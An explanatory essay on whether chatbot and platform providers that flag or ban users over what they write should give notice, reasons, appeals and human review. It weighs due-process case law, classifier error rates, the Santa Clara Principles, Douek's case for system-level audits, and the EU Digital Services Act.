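# Whether AI systems that flag speech should give users notice, appeal and human review

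## How AI systems flag speech, and what due process means

Companies that run chatbots and social media platforms use automated systems to scan what people write and upload. These systems flag a message, conversation or account that may break a rule or signal danger. Many flags lead only to a refused reply. Others lead to a ban, and a small number lead the company to pass the user's identity or conversations to the police. People disagree about whether the company must then tell the user, give reasons, hear an appeal or have a human review the case. Understanding that disagreement requires some knowledge of how detection systems work and of an older body of law on how officials must treat a person before they take something away.

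### One message, from flag to consequence

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot how a character might poison a business partner and get away with it. The provider's detection tools scan the question. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the main tools as classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and hash matching compares the hash of an upload with the hashes of material already known to be illegal. Companies use it mostly to detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It doesn't apply to the novelist's question, which is new text.

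A classifier is a model that scores new text for a type of violation and flags anything above a set threshold. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are versions of Claude, the company's chatbot model. Several can run at once during a conversation, each monitoring for one kind of harm. OpenAI's report on its practices in 2024 under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) describes a model that sorts text and images into categories such as harassment, self-harm and violence. A question about poisoning someone might well score high for violence.

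Some flags are based on a pattern of messages rather than a single one. OpenAI points out that a message can look harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern across conversations. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for patterns of misuse at the account level. A novelist who asks forty questions about poison in a month is therefore in a different position from one who asks once, and would find it harder to defend herself because no single message is the problem.

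The next step may involve no person. Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt, the background text that guides the model, to make the reply more guarded. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the model from replying. The novelist might notice only an oddly cautious answer. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the typical result on ChatGPT is a warning or a blocked reply, and a ban follows only in very limited circumstances. In 2024 OpenAI also ran an automated system that tracked each account's history of violations and sent warnings. Users could lose access to one service or their whole account for repeated misuse.

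Other flags go to people. In its April 2026 post on violence, OpenAI wrote that trained personnel assess flagged accounts and conversations in context. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case for closer review. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, which covers every kind of violation, says only that the company's team "may review" flagged content. Together, the two documents suggest that some flags reach a reviewer and others never do. Limited capacity is one likely reason. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to search.

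An enforcement action is what the provider does to the user after a flag, and the range of actions has been growing. *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (Technopolis News, 2026) reported that in November 2026 OpenAI introduced 24-hour suspensions for users who ask ChatGPT for material that sexualises children. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) described another new measure that will let ChatGPT end a chat automatically when the user seems fixated on violence. After several such endings, OpenAI may pause the account. A ban is more severe. A ban for violence can extend to the user's other accounts, and OpenAI takes steps to stop the same person from opening new ones.

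The last kind of consequence is a report to an outside organization. Providers report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US body. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* counts 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026. Hash matches produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for previously unknown material produced 2,018. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. According to Constantin, it made more than 200 of these referrals in the third quarter of 2026.

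A flag can leave a record for years even if the user sees no result. If Anthropic's systems flag a chat as violating its usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven.

### Two kinds of error

If the novelist's question breaks no rule and signals no danger, the flag on it is a false positive. A false negative occurs when a real poisoner's message scores below the threshold and the system doesn't flag it.

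In a hypothetical set of a million messages, 100 are dangerous. With a low threshold, the classifier catches 95 of the 100 but also flags 1,000 harmless messages. With a high threshold, it flags only 100 harmless messages but catches just 60 dangerous ones. Raising the threshold therefore avoids 900 false flags and misses 35 more dangerous messages. Moving the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error, because it doesn't change the score the classifier gives each message.

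At the low setting in this example, the classifier correctly leaves 99.9% of harmless messages unflagged, yet more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong. Harmless messages outnumber dangerous ones so heavily that even a tiny error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones. A provider can therefore quote an impressive accuracy figure even though most of the people it flags sent nothing dangerous.

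Anthropic built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and tested it on hundreds of synthetic prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, which Anthropic took to suggest that it would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The test was too small to strongly support that conclusion. Overall accuracy was 96.2%, which, with no false positives, implies that only about a quarter of the prompts were benign. Even if a classifier flags none of 100 benign prompts, its actual false positive rate could be nearly 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

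The missing errors then appeared in real traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic does not give a count, so the example shows that such mistakes occur but not how often.

A better classifier, unlike a different threshold, can ease the trade-off because it changes the scores themselves. The image classifier that OpenAI released to partner companies in November 2026 flagged 48% fewer images in early tests while catching the same number of abusive ones, according to Technopolis News. At least 48% of the images flagged by the tool it was compared with were therefore not abusive. The published figures do not show how many of the remaining flags were also wrong.

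A provider can also use different thresholds for different purposes. For example, it can require a higher score for a ban than for a more cautious reply.

False negatives also tend to go unnoticed, whereas a user with a false positive may notice and complain. In describing its work against child sexual exploitation, OpenAI says its internal experts review a case only when a classifier has flagged potential abuse, so a case the classifier misses does not reach them by that route. Appeals cannot catch these misses, because users have no reason to appeal when they haven't been flagged.

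### Review before the action and review on appeal

Human review means that a person with the power to change the result examines the flag or the appeal. It can happen before the provider acts or after the user objects, and a provider can offer either without the other. Arguments about flagged users often treat the two as one safeguard.

OpenAI reported that in 2024, violations that could lead to the loss of an account were "typically" the result of manual review by trained agents. Users who lost their accounts could generally appeal to a human agent. When a classifier flagged an image as suspected CSAM, OpenAI removed it temporarily, and a human moderator then examined it. The company took the steps that were hard to undo only if the moderator judged the image illegal, in which case it removed the image permanently and reported it to NCMEC.

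Reviewing flags before acting on them protects everyone in the review queue, including people who would never file an appeal, before they lose anything. But the reviewer sees only the flag and the conversation, so a novelist has no chance to explain that the flagged text was for a novel. An appeal lets her explain, but it helps only users who learn of the action and contest it, and they may be without their accounts while they wait. An appeal can get an account reopened, but it can't undo some other consequences, such as the police having learned a user's name.

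The number of bans also affects when human review is practical. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Its reasons for bans include some that have little to do with speech, such as opening an account from an unsupported location, so the number of bans over what people wrote must be smaller. Still, having a person review every ban beforehand would take much more work than reviewing only the bans that users dispute.

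### What due process requires

Due process is the principle that an authority must follow a fair procedure when it takes something important from a person. It governs how the authority decides, not whether the underlying rule is a good one. Its usual elements are notice of the decision, reasons for it, a chance to answer, an impartial decision-maker and some form of appeal. These elements depend on one another. If a company tells the novelist only that her account "violated our policies", she has notice but cannot answer, because she doesn't know which of her messages needs explaining. She lacks what writers on automated decisions call contestability, the ability to challenge a decision with enough information to have it reconsidered.

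The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) is a classic American statement of these requirements. Residents of New York City sued after officials stopped their welfare payments or threatened to. One of them, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments for refusing counselling and rehabilitation for drug addiction, though he said he did not use drugs. Officials restored his payments the day after he filed his complaint, without settling whether he was right.

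By the time the case reached the Court, the city was sending recipients a letter with reasons and giving them seven days to ask a higher official to review the file, with a written statement in support. If the official upheld the decision, payments stopped at once, and the recipient could have a full hearing afterwards. The Court held that this was not enough. Before stopping payments, the city had to give the recipient timely notice detailing the reasons, and a chance to present evidence and arguments in person and to confront adverse witnesses. The decision-maker had to state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it, and could not have taken part in the determination under review.

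In *Goldberg*, the Court required a hearing before welfare benefits were cut off because someone wrongly denied them could lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". A blacklisted government contractor or a dismissed public employee, by contrast, would not usually be left immediately destitute. The justices also acknowledged that some government benefits can end without a prior hearing, and cited older cases in which officials had acted first to protect the public, for instance by seizing food unfit to eat. Their reasoning is narrower than a demand for a trial before every adverse decision, which is how *Goldberg* is sometimes remembered.

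Six years later, the U.S. Supreme Court made the weighing explicit in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about Social Security disability payments. Unlike in *Goldberg*, the Court held that the recipient had no right to an evidentiary hearing before the payments stopped. A later hearing was sufficient, and according to *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*, a recipient who won it was entitled to full back payment. Six justices formed the majority, and the text reprinted by the Social Security Administration lists two dissenters, including Justice Brennan, who had written the opinion in *Goldberg*.

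"Due process is flexible", the Court held, and how much of it a person should get depends on three factors, which *Mathews v. Eldridge Test* sets out in short form:

1. the private interest at stake, meaning what the person stands to lose;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take it from them by mistake, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, which includes the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

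Roughly, an extra safeguard is worth requiring when the wrongful losses it would prevent, weighted by their severity, outweigh the burden it places on the public, though the Court attached no numbers to this. The second factor covers both how often the existing procedure errs and whether the added step would catch those errors, so a high error rate alone does not justify a hearing or a human reviewer. The core of any procedure is a chance to be heard "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner", a phrase the U.S. Supreme Court took from an earlier case.

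Constitutional due process does not bind OpenAI or Anthropic, because they are private companies. *Goldberg* applied the Fourteenth Amendment, which restrains the states, and the Court noted that ending welfare payments "involves state action". *Mathews* applied the Fifth Amendment to a federal agency. A company that closes a customer's account is neither a state nor a federal agency, so a banned user cannot sue it for failing to provide the hearing that New York owed Juan DeJesus. The Constitution provides terms for discussing the dispute and a way to weigh the interests in it, but private providers' duty has to come from another source.

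A duty to give users a fair procedure could come from statute, as it does in the European Union for services that the DSA covers. It could also come from contract, though a company's terms commit it only to what it chose to write. OpenAI's moderation page, for example, says that the company "may" notify users of an enforcement action and "may" reassess it when they appeal. Or the duty could rest on the ethical view that anyone with this much power over what another person can say, or over whether the police hear about it, owes that person a fair procedure whether or not a law or contract requires one. People could invoke that ethical duty to criticise a statute or a company's terms for giving too little, but the novelist could not enforce it.

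## The case for giving flagged users notice, an appeal and a human reviewer

Supporters of a general duty think that any provider that suspends or bans a user over what the user wrote should tell the user, give its reasons and offer an appeal to a human, whatever the kind of violation and whether or not a statute requires it. The main proposals apply the duty to enforcement actions and not to flags alone, so they would do little for a novelist whose question about poison drew only a cautious reply. Supporters make four arguments, which concern error, lawful speech, the provider's power and the size of the user's loss. They developed most of these for welfare offices and social media, and some apply to chatbots better than others.

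### Where the idea came from

The idea began with government computer systems. Citron's 2008 paper *Technological Due Process* described how automated systems were cutting people off from Medicaid and food stamps and keeping others off planes. Some systems gave no notice, others sent notices that barely explained the decision, and the benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step. The Constitution already required these agencies to treat people fairly, but Citron argued that automation had made the required hearings much less useful.

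In *Big Data and Due Process*, Crawford and Schultz (2013) extended the idea to private companies. They argued that people whom companies judge by analysing their data, often in secret, should have rights similar to those a court would give them, including notice of the prediction, a chance to examine and correct the evidence, and a neutral adjudicator. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) called for similar rights for people whom an automated score puts in the wrong category. A mistaken flag closely fits that description, since a classifier gives the novelist's message a high score and the provider treats her as a possible poisoner.

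Civil-society groups then turned the idea into a standard for online platforms. In the first Santa Clara Principles, from 2018, they asked companies to tell users which policy they had violated and how to appeal, and they stressed human review. A coalition of 14 organisations, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, published a fuller version in 2021. Under the revised Santa Clara Principles, a notice should contain:

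- an excerpt or link that identifies the content;
- the specific clause it violated;
- how the company detected it, for instance by automated means;
- any part a government played, unless the law forbids saying so;
- how to appeal, and by when.

The user should be able to read the notice even after losing the account. Appeals should go to someone who took no part in the first decision and who knows the language and cultural context. That reviewer should consider any new information and explain the result. The coalition allows exceptions for spam, phishing and malware, and wants companies to prioritize appeals against the most severe restrictions. Twelve large companies, including Google and Meta, had endorsed the principles by 2021. Endorsement is not legally binding, and the coalition states that it did not design the principles as a template for regulation.

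Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that US law should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, as EU data protection law already does for some of them, in addition to audits and other system-wide controls. To create this right, lawmakers can set precise rules, such as a reply within 30 days, or a looser standard, such as a reply within a reasonable time. They can regulate only the procedure or also the grounds on which the user should win. One of the existing schemes Kaminski and Urban study is the US law on disputed credit card charges, under which private companies investigate large numbers of customer complaints.

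The most detailed argument for human reviewers is in *Content Moderation by AI Systems*, by the Israeli law professor Fischman-Afori. Fischman-Afori asks for understandable reasons, an objective review in which a human exercises discretion, and a chance for the user to be heard, at least on appeal, and considers even the DSA too weak on the last two points.

### Finding and correcting errors

The argument from error is that users often have information that would show a flag to be wrong, but can supply it only if they know what the provider suspects. A novelist flagged for asking about poison can send a draft chapter if the notice quotes her question, but not if she has to guess which of several hundred messages was flagged.

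Correcting one person's case can also expose a fault that affects many others. In Colorado, a programming error imposed income and asset limits on Medicaid patients with breast cancer, in violation of federal and state law. Citron argues that courts applying the *Mathews* test tend to miss the wider benefit of finding such a fault, because they compare the cost of extra procedure with the gain to one person. Suppose an expert examination of a system costs $50,000 and saves one claimant $2,000. If the same fault would have cost 1,000 other people $2,000 each, correcting it once also prevents about $2 million in further losses.

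This applies to chatbots too, but imperfectly. When Anthropic's nuclear classifier flagged conversations about events in the Middle East, one successful appeal could in principle have revealed the pattern behind all of them. But a classifier is harder to correct than a benefits program, whose written rules a programmer can fix exactly. A classifier learns from examples, and retraining it to spare one group of messages may change its scores for others. The wider benefit also depends on the provider using appeals to look for faults, because a reviewer who only reopens an account helps just one person.

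Appeals can also draw attention to wrongful flags, which tend to get less of it than missed threats. Citron observes that if a terrorist got past the US government's "No Fly" list, officials might study the algorithm and fix it, but they probably wouldn't if it stopped a four-year-old. Chatbot providers have a similar incentive, because the press is more likely to cover a killer they missed than a novelist they wrongly banned. A provider that learned only from the threats it missed would flag more and more people, whereas successful appeals give it evidence that it is also flagging people wrongly.

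Fischman-Afori bases the argument for a human reviewer on administrative law's rule against fettering discretion, which requires an official to consider the circumstances of each case and not apply a policy mechanically. An AI system compares a message with past examples. Because the novelist's question resembles a poisoner's, a second automated check may repeat the mistake, whereas a person can ask how her case differs. However, an automated reviewer can correct an earlier one if it has more context. Anthropic's second tool correctly classified the Middle East conversations as harmless after reviewing several of them together.

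Citron warns that human reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's result even against contrary evidence, and recommends training them about it and making them explain in detail why they relied on the system. Fischman-Afori accepts that human involvement is slow and expensive and may not produce better outcomes, but argues that efficiency is not the highest value when individual rights are at stake. That reply is fair on speed and expense but weak on outcomes, because a reviewer who doesn't catch mistakes does little to protect rights.

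Fischman-Afori also doubts that AI systems can give reasons that mean anything to a person, since their output is statistical. This is less of an obstacle for most bans, because a provider can quote the message and name the rule without explaining how the model works, and the user needs little more than that to respond. Flags based on a pattern are harder to explain because the notice has to describe the pattern, such as forty questions over a month.

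An explanation may matter to a user even when it doesn't change the decision. Crawford and Schultz draw on legal theorists who think a person may want to know why a decision went against her to protect her reputation, or because not knowing leaves a gap in how she understands herself. On this view, a provider owes an explanation even to a user it was right to ban. This supports giving users notice and reasons much more than it supports giving them an appeal.

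### Discouraging lawful speech

Unexplained penalties may affect even users who are never penalized. If users can't tell where the limit is and the penalty for crossing it is severe, cautious users will avoid lawful subjects near it. A nurse, for example, might avoid asking about overdoses. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) cites earlier research in which social media users often first learned of a rule by breaking it, in many cases by accident. A notice that names the rule at least makes the limit clearer from then on.

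The provider's incentives may make matters worse. Fischman-Afori points to the US system for copyright complaints, in which complying with a complaint protects platforms from liability, so they have little reason to investigate it. They remove large amounts of material, some of which a court would have allowed. A chatbot provider that is unsure about a user is in a similar position. It risks blame if it keeps a dangerous user, but may lose only one subscription if it bans a harmless one. Appeals make a wrongful ban more of a burden for the provider, since someone has to handle them.

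The copyright example shows companies removing too much, not users holding back, although writers on moderation call both a "chilling effect". Showing that chatbot users avoid lawful questions would require research on those users. Fair procedure could remove only part of users' fear. A right to appeal will do little to reassure someone who doesn't want a stranger to read her questions about an illness.

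### One company in every role

Due process has traditionally separated the people who write laws from those who judge individual cases. Crawford and Schultz argue that big data blurs this separation. In their account, the designer of the algorithm acts as the lawmaker, the person who oversees the queries as the executive, and the computer's output as the judge, with little or no regulation of how these roles interact. A chatbot provider likewise writes the usage policy, builds the classifier that detects violations, imposes the ban and decides the appeal.

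If the problem is that one company holds all these roles, an appeal to another of its employees is a weak solution. The Santa Clara Principles require a reviewer who took no part in the first decision. That reviewer isn't judging their own work, but still works for the company. Crawford and Schultz propose a neutral data arbiter, and suggest that the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, could investigate complaints. If the argument from power succeeds, it supports review by an outside body, which goes well beyond a right to a human reviewer.

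Providers can answer that users accepted these arrangements when they agreed to the terms. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), a book chapter on automated adjudication, argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic human rights by contract, even if a utilitarian calculation suggests they would be better off. This argument has some force against consumer terms that users cannot negotiate. But it assumes that fair procedure from a private company is a basic right, which a provider would dispute.

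### What a banned user loses

A user whose post is removed from a platform keeps the rest of the account, but a banned chatbot user loses a general tool for writing, programming and study, and possibly the work stored in it. Professional platform moderators also treat account bans as more serious than post removals. *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, a submission by Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues to the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, recommends "the highest possible levels of procedural justice that are practical". Ideally, a person would review every permanent ban of an established account before it took effect, and the user could then appeal within a set time.

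Skeadas and colleagues limit prior human review to established accounts run by humans, because each review is expensive and one person with a script can create hundreds of accounts per second. The same limit would make their proposal more practical for a company such as Anthropic, which bans millions of accounts a year and could reserve prior review for accounts with a real history of use.

Banned chatbot users have started to make similar demands. No AI Lockout, a student-led campaign, began in 2026 after Anthropic banned an organiser's father, who paid for its Claude Max plan. According to the campaign, the notice mentioned suspicious signals and the usage policy but no particular act. He appealed through a form and sent several follow-up emails over three to four weeks, but no human responded. The final reply did not specify the policy violation, and he could not view or export his old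 conversations. The organisers want clear reasons, real human review, warnings where appropriate, access to data after a ban and a path back to the service. They say they are not asking companies to drop safety measures.

One family's account can't show how often providers ban people by mistake, or even that this ban was a mistake. The mention of suspicious signals also makes it unclear whether he was banned for anything he wrote. The case is better evidence of what banned users want, and some of that doesn't require an appeal. A provider could automatically let most banned users download their conversations, except for illegal or dangerous material. That would reduce the loss and cost far less than a human reviewer.

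### How closely a ban resembles a public sanction

Much of this reasoning comes from the law on how the state treats people, so its strength depends partly on how closely a chatbot ban resembles a penalty imposed by the state. Like a state, the provider accuses the user of breaking a rule she had no part in making, imposes a penalty and may try to stop her from returning. But it cannot fine or imprison her, and she can usually turn to a competitor. *Challenging the Machine*, a work on government AI systems, describes the ability to contest government decisions as a constitutional requirement and "not merely a best practice". Private chatbot companies in the United States are generally not required to let users contest their decisions, though doing so is a best practice.

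Crawford and Schultz cite two U.S. Supreme Court cases that are relevant to chatbot bans. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), officials had posted the names of supposed excessive drinkers, and nobody was then allowed to supply them with alcohol. The Court held that this deprived them of liberty. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), it rejected the claim of a man whose name had appeared on a flyer of "active shoplifters", because a damaging label was not enough by itself. In the earlier case, the label had also taken away a right that state law recognised. A chatbot ban usually involves neither a public label nor the loss of a right that existed before the contract. A police referral is more serious because the label reaches the state.

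A California case from 1974 is closer because it involved a private body, an orthodontists' society that had turned down an applicant. In a passage that Crawford and Schultz quote, the court said that such associations should give an applicant adequate notice of the "charges" and a reasonable opportunity to respond, though it let them design the procedure. US courts have therefore sometimes expected fair procedure from private organisations. But a professional society can do more damage to someone's career than a chatbot company with several competitors. The comparison would be stronger if employers began to require a particular assistant, or if a ban by one provider led others to exclude the same person.

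The public cases also bear on when a hearing should happen. Few banned users lose the means to live while they wait, so most are closer to the disability claimant in *Mathews*, for whom a later hearing was enough, than to the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*, who were entitled to one before their benefits ended. But reopening an account can't make up for a missed deadline the way back payment could make up for the disability claimant's lost income. This is more a reason to decide appeals quickly than to hold a hearing before every ban.

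### Speech without an audience

Some people would object that a chatbot ban suppresses no speech. When a platform removes a post, it silences the author and deprives readers of what she wrote, but a private chat has no readers, and the banned novelist can still publish her novel. The objection weakens part of the case, because Fischman-Afori is concerned with access to content and the health of democratic debate, and a private conversation does not directly contribute to either.

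But freedom of expression also includes the freedom to seek and receive information, under Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the Santa Clara Principles cite. Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom or a tenant's rights is seeking information, even without an audience. No AI Lockout's organisers compare AI tools to public libraries for this reason. The comparison goes too far if it implies that every company must serve everyone, as a public institution might have to, because the freedom to seek information doesn't oblige any particular company to supply it. But that freedom does give a company that offers information to the general public a reason not to cut people off arbitrarily.

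People also use chatbots to work out what they think before they say it to anyone. Neil Richards, a legal scholar whom Crawford and Schultz quote, argues that privacy protects our intellectual activities by "shielding them from the unwanted gaze or interference of others". The novelist's questions are part of writing her book. If she drops a scene because she fears a ban, her future readers lose it, even though nobody else saw the chat.

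The provider can also often wait for a human review before banning someone over a private chat, unless the user is seeking dangerous help or may be about to hurt someone. Nobody else sees the chat during the review, whereas a public threat can do more harm the longer it stays up.

However, if being watched against one's will is itself a harm, as Richards argues, human review adds to it whenever an employee reads a private conversation. Requiring a person to check every flag would expose many more conversations, including those of users who would never have been penalized. An appeal mostly avoids this because the user chooses to have someone look at the case. Privacy is therefore a reason to prefer review at the user's request, even though checking every flag would catch some mistakes before they did damage.

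## The case for auditing the system instead of hearing each appeal

Reviewing a flag before a ban and hearing an appeal afterwards both mean looking at one user's case. Some scholars think this is the wrong focus when a company makes millions of decisions. They want regulators and the public to examine how the whole system performs, including how often it makes mistakes and about whom, and they want the company to correct the causes. The best-known version of this argument, by the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, is about social media, but most of it applies to chatbots too.

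### Douek's argument

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) argues that giving users more notice, reasons and appeals produces "accountability theatre", because the most important moderation decisions come before any individual case. These rights would be the obvious improvements if moderation matched a common picture that Douek thinks is misleading, in which a company writes rules as a legislature would, moderators apply them to one post after another, and users who object appeal to someone higher up, as in a court.

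Those earlier decisions include what a classifier looks for, where the company sets the threshold, how many reviewers it hires and which languages they read. In a conversation with Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show*, a podcast, Douek described the "break-glass" measures that Facebook announced when it expected unrest. Facebook enforced its rules more strictly, which platforms say causes more false positives. A moderator hearing an appeal can decide whether a post broke a rule, but not whether the company should have been so strict then. Likewise, in the earlier example of a million messages, lowering the threshold added 900 false flags, and the threshold would stay where it was even if all 900 users appealed and won.

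A company also has to choose which kind of error to favor. Early in the pandemic, Facebook blocked volunteer mask makers while enforcing a ban on mask advertisements. A looser filter would have spared them but let through more sellers of counterfeit masks. Restoring one volunteer's post on appeal doesn't settle how many such mistakes are acceptable.

The people who appeal also differ from the people a system harms. Douek told Hendrix that Meta's Oversight Board had received 20 appeals from people whose own content had been removed for every one from someone who wanted another person's content removed. Users care more about their own posts, so the ratio is poor evidence that wrongful removals are 20 times as common as posts wrongly left up. With private chats, only the first kind of appeal is possible, because no outsider can complain that the company let a conversation continue. That may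 be less of a problem than it sounds, because missed dangers already get more attention than wrongful bans.

Eder (2024) adds in *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* that relying on appeals leaves individuals to hold a company to account. By contrast, the state is expected to make sure food and medicine are safe without waiting for each customer to complain.

Finally, a successful appeal can leave the cause of the error unfixed. According to *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, companies commonly review appeals with the same tools, systems and structures they used for the original decisions. This keeps decisions consistent, but a reviewer working from the same faulty guidance is likely to repeat the mistake. A reviewer who does catch it may reopen the account but leave the classifier unchanged.

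### The alternatives

Companies could instead publish their error rates. Staff or outside experts would re-examine a random sample of decisions, and the company would report how often the original was wrong, by language and by group of users. Douek told Hendrix that existing transparency reports, which count removals, had left her "none the wiser" about how effectively Facebook enforced its rules. Error rates would be more useful, but rates by group are hard to produce because a chatbot provider often doesn't know a user's ethnicity or first language, and asking everyone would be intrusive. Companies can avoid this problem by testing the classifier on a prepared set of messages.

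Independent auditors could run those tests, so the public would not have to rely on a company's own account. Regulators and outside researchers would also need access to the company's data to check the auditors' work. Douek proposes that companies publish annual plans for enforcing their rules, then report on whether they followed those plans.

Douek also wants to separate enforcement staff from colleagues with other incentives. Press reports had described lobbyists and growth teams at Facebook interfering in moderators' decisions. Separating the departments, as banks do, would protect even users who never appeal, whereas an appeal might correct the result for one user. A company could also separate the people who write its rules from those who apply them, so that nobody could reinterpret a rule to justify a ban already made. These separations would still fall short of the neutral arbiter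 that Crawford and Schultz want.

### A classifier that misreads a dialect

Suppose a chatbot provider's classifier for threats misreads a dialect in which friends greet each other with mock insults. It wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless messages in the standard form of the language and one in 100 in the dialect. Each wrong flag suspends a different user. Only 2% of the suspended dialect speakers appeal, compared with 9% of the other suspended users, perhaps because the appeal form is in the standard language. I invented these figures, but Blackwell cites research finding that marginalised social media users face disproportionate moderation, partly because automated enforcement is imprecise.

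| | Standard form | Dialect |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless messages in a month | 10,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Wrongful suspensions | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Appeals from those users | 900 | 100 |
| Expected flags in an audit of 10,000 harmless messages | 10 | 100 |

Even if reviewers grant all 1,000 appeals, 14,000 people remain suspended, and the classifier will wrongly suspend about as many again next month. If 20 reviewers share the work equally, each sees about five dialect cases among 50 and could easily miss the pattern. Counting successful appeals by dialect would help, but it would still understate the disparity. There is one successful appeal for every 5,000 harmless dialect messages and one for about every 11,000 harmless messages in the standard form, so the classifier would look roughly twice as error-prone on the dialect when it is actually ten times as error-prone.

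An auditor could collect 10,000 harmless messages in the dialect and 10,000 in the standard form, have speakers confirm that they are harmless, and run them through the classifier. If it flagged about 100 of the dialect messages and 10 of the others, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor could then test a repair on new messages. Reducing the dialect's error rate to that of the standard form would prevent about 4,500 wrongful suspensions a month, mostly of people who would never have appealed.

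The audit may also take less time. Hearing 1,000 appeals a month at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours. Checking 20,000 short messages at 15 seconds each takes about 83 hours, and the auditor doesn't have to repeat it every month.

But the auditor has to know to test this dialect. A random sample of 10,000 harmless messages from all traffic would contain only about 480 in the dialect, and the classifier would flag about five of them. If someone appeals and explains that the "threat" is how people say hello in her town, the auditor could learn which dialect to test.

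### Replies to the argument

In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a reply to Douek, Klonick (2023) accepts that individual remedies often come "too late" and offer "too little". But Klonick rejects the choice between individual rights and systemic reform, because individual decisions are part of the system. In Klonick's earlier account of platforms, moderators' judgments about single posts fed back into the automated filters, which changed regularly as a result. Appeals could help update a classifier in the same way.

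An audit by itself restores nobody's account. A provider could reduce this problem by running the repaired classifier on the messages behind past suspensions and reopening accounts whose messages it no longer flags. Anthropic keeps flagged text for up to two years, so it could do this for many old cases. In the dialect example, this could help most of the 4,900 speakers who never appealed.

It would do nothing for the 9,100 suspended users of the standard form who didn't appeal. Their suspensions are just as wrongful, but they come from an error rate of one in 1,000, which an auditor might reasonably accept. The novelist banned for asking about poison could easily be in that group, and she would still be banned even if the audit found that the system works well. I think the best reason to keep appeals even where audits are excellent is that an appeal can correct a mistake peculiar to one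 person, while audits are good at finding mistakes with a shared cause. The novelist also couldn't learn from an error rate which message caused her ban.

Audits can also become mere show. Klonick cites Ethan Bernstein's research on factories, which found that closer observation can lead people to hide what they do. A provider that knew which messages an auditor would use could tune its classifier to pass the test without improving it for users.

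It is also unclear what standard the auditor should apply. Klonick warns against giving a government agency open-ended power to enforce an undefined idea of "quality" in decisions about speech. Eder compares moderation with pollution. A regulator can measure a factory's carbon dioxide emissions and set a limit, but harm to public debate has no comparable unit, and a government that set a limit on it would gain influence over what people say.

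Douek proposes assessing whether companies effectively enforce their own rules. This keeps the government further from decisions about speech, but it does nothing about bad rules. For example, a provider that prohibited every question about poison could ban a novelist for asking one and still get a perfect score.

The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Douek's proposals include a complaints mechanism and aggregated claims, which would let many users' complaints be considered together, and Eder treats systemic duties as a complement to individual remedies. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the next reviewer a company hires should hear appeals or test the classifier.

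### The EU's risk assessments and audits

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) combines the two approaches by giving users individual rights and regulating large services as systems. Article 34 requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services, including their algorithms, at least once a year and before introducing features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly EU users, and they will cover ChatGPT's search function from January 2027, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026).

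Article 35 requires the companies to reduce the risks they find. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains that the companies must consider how their measures affect fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. A company that lowers a threshold to catch more threats should therefore consider the harmless speech it will also catch. Article 37 requires each company to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must recommend improvements whenever an opinion is not positive.

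These duties could in principle expose the dialect problem, but early audits were not designed to find it. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports from the first round. On Articles 34 and 35, auditors mostly checked whether a company had a documented process and had linked each risk to a response. A company could pass this check without anyone testing its classifier on dialect messages.

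Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, found similar weaknesses in audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They studied rules on recommendations, advertising and minors, so their findings are only indirect evidence about moderation. The auditors used methods from financial auditing, which check whether a control exists and works at one moment. Solarova and colleagues recommend simulating users and observing how the algorithm responds, much as the auditor does in the dialect example. They also cite a study in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented. An auditor who relies on a company's explanations may therefore be relying on false information.

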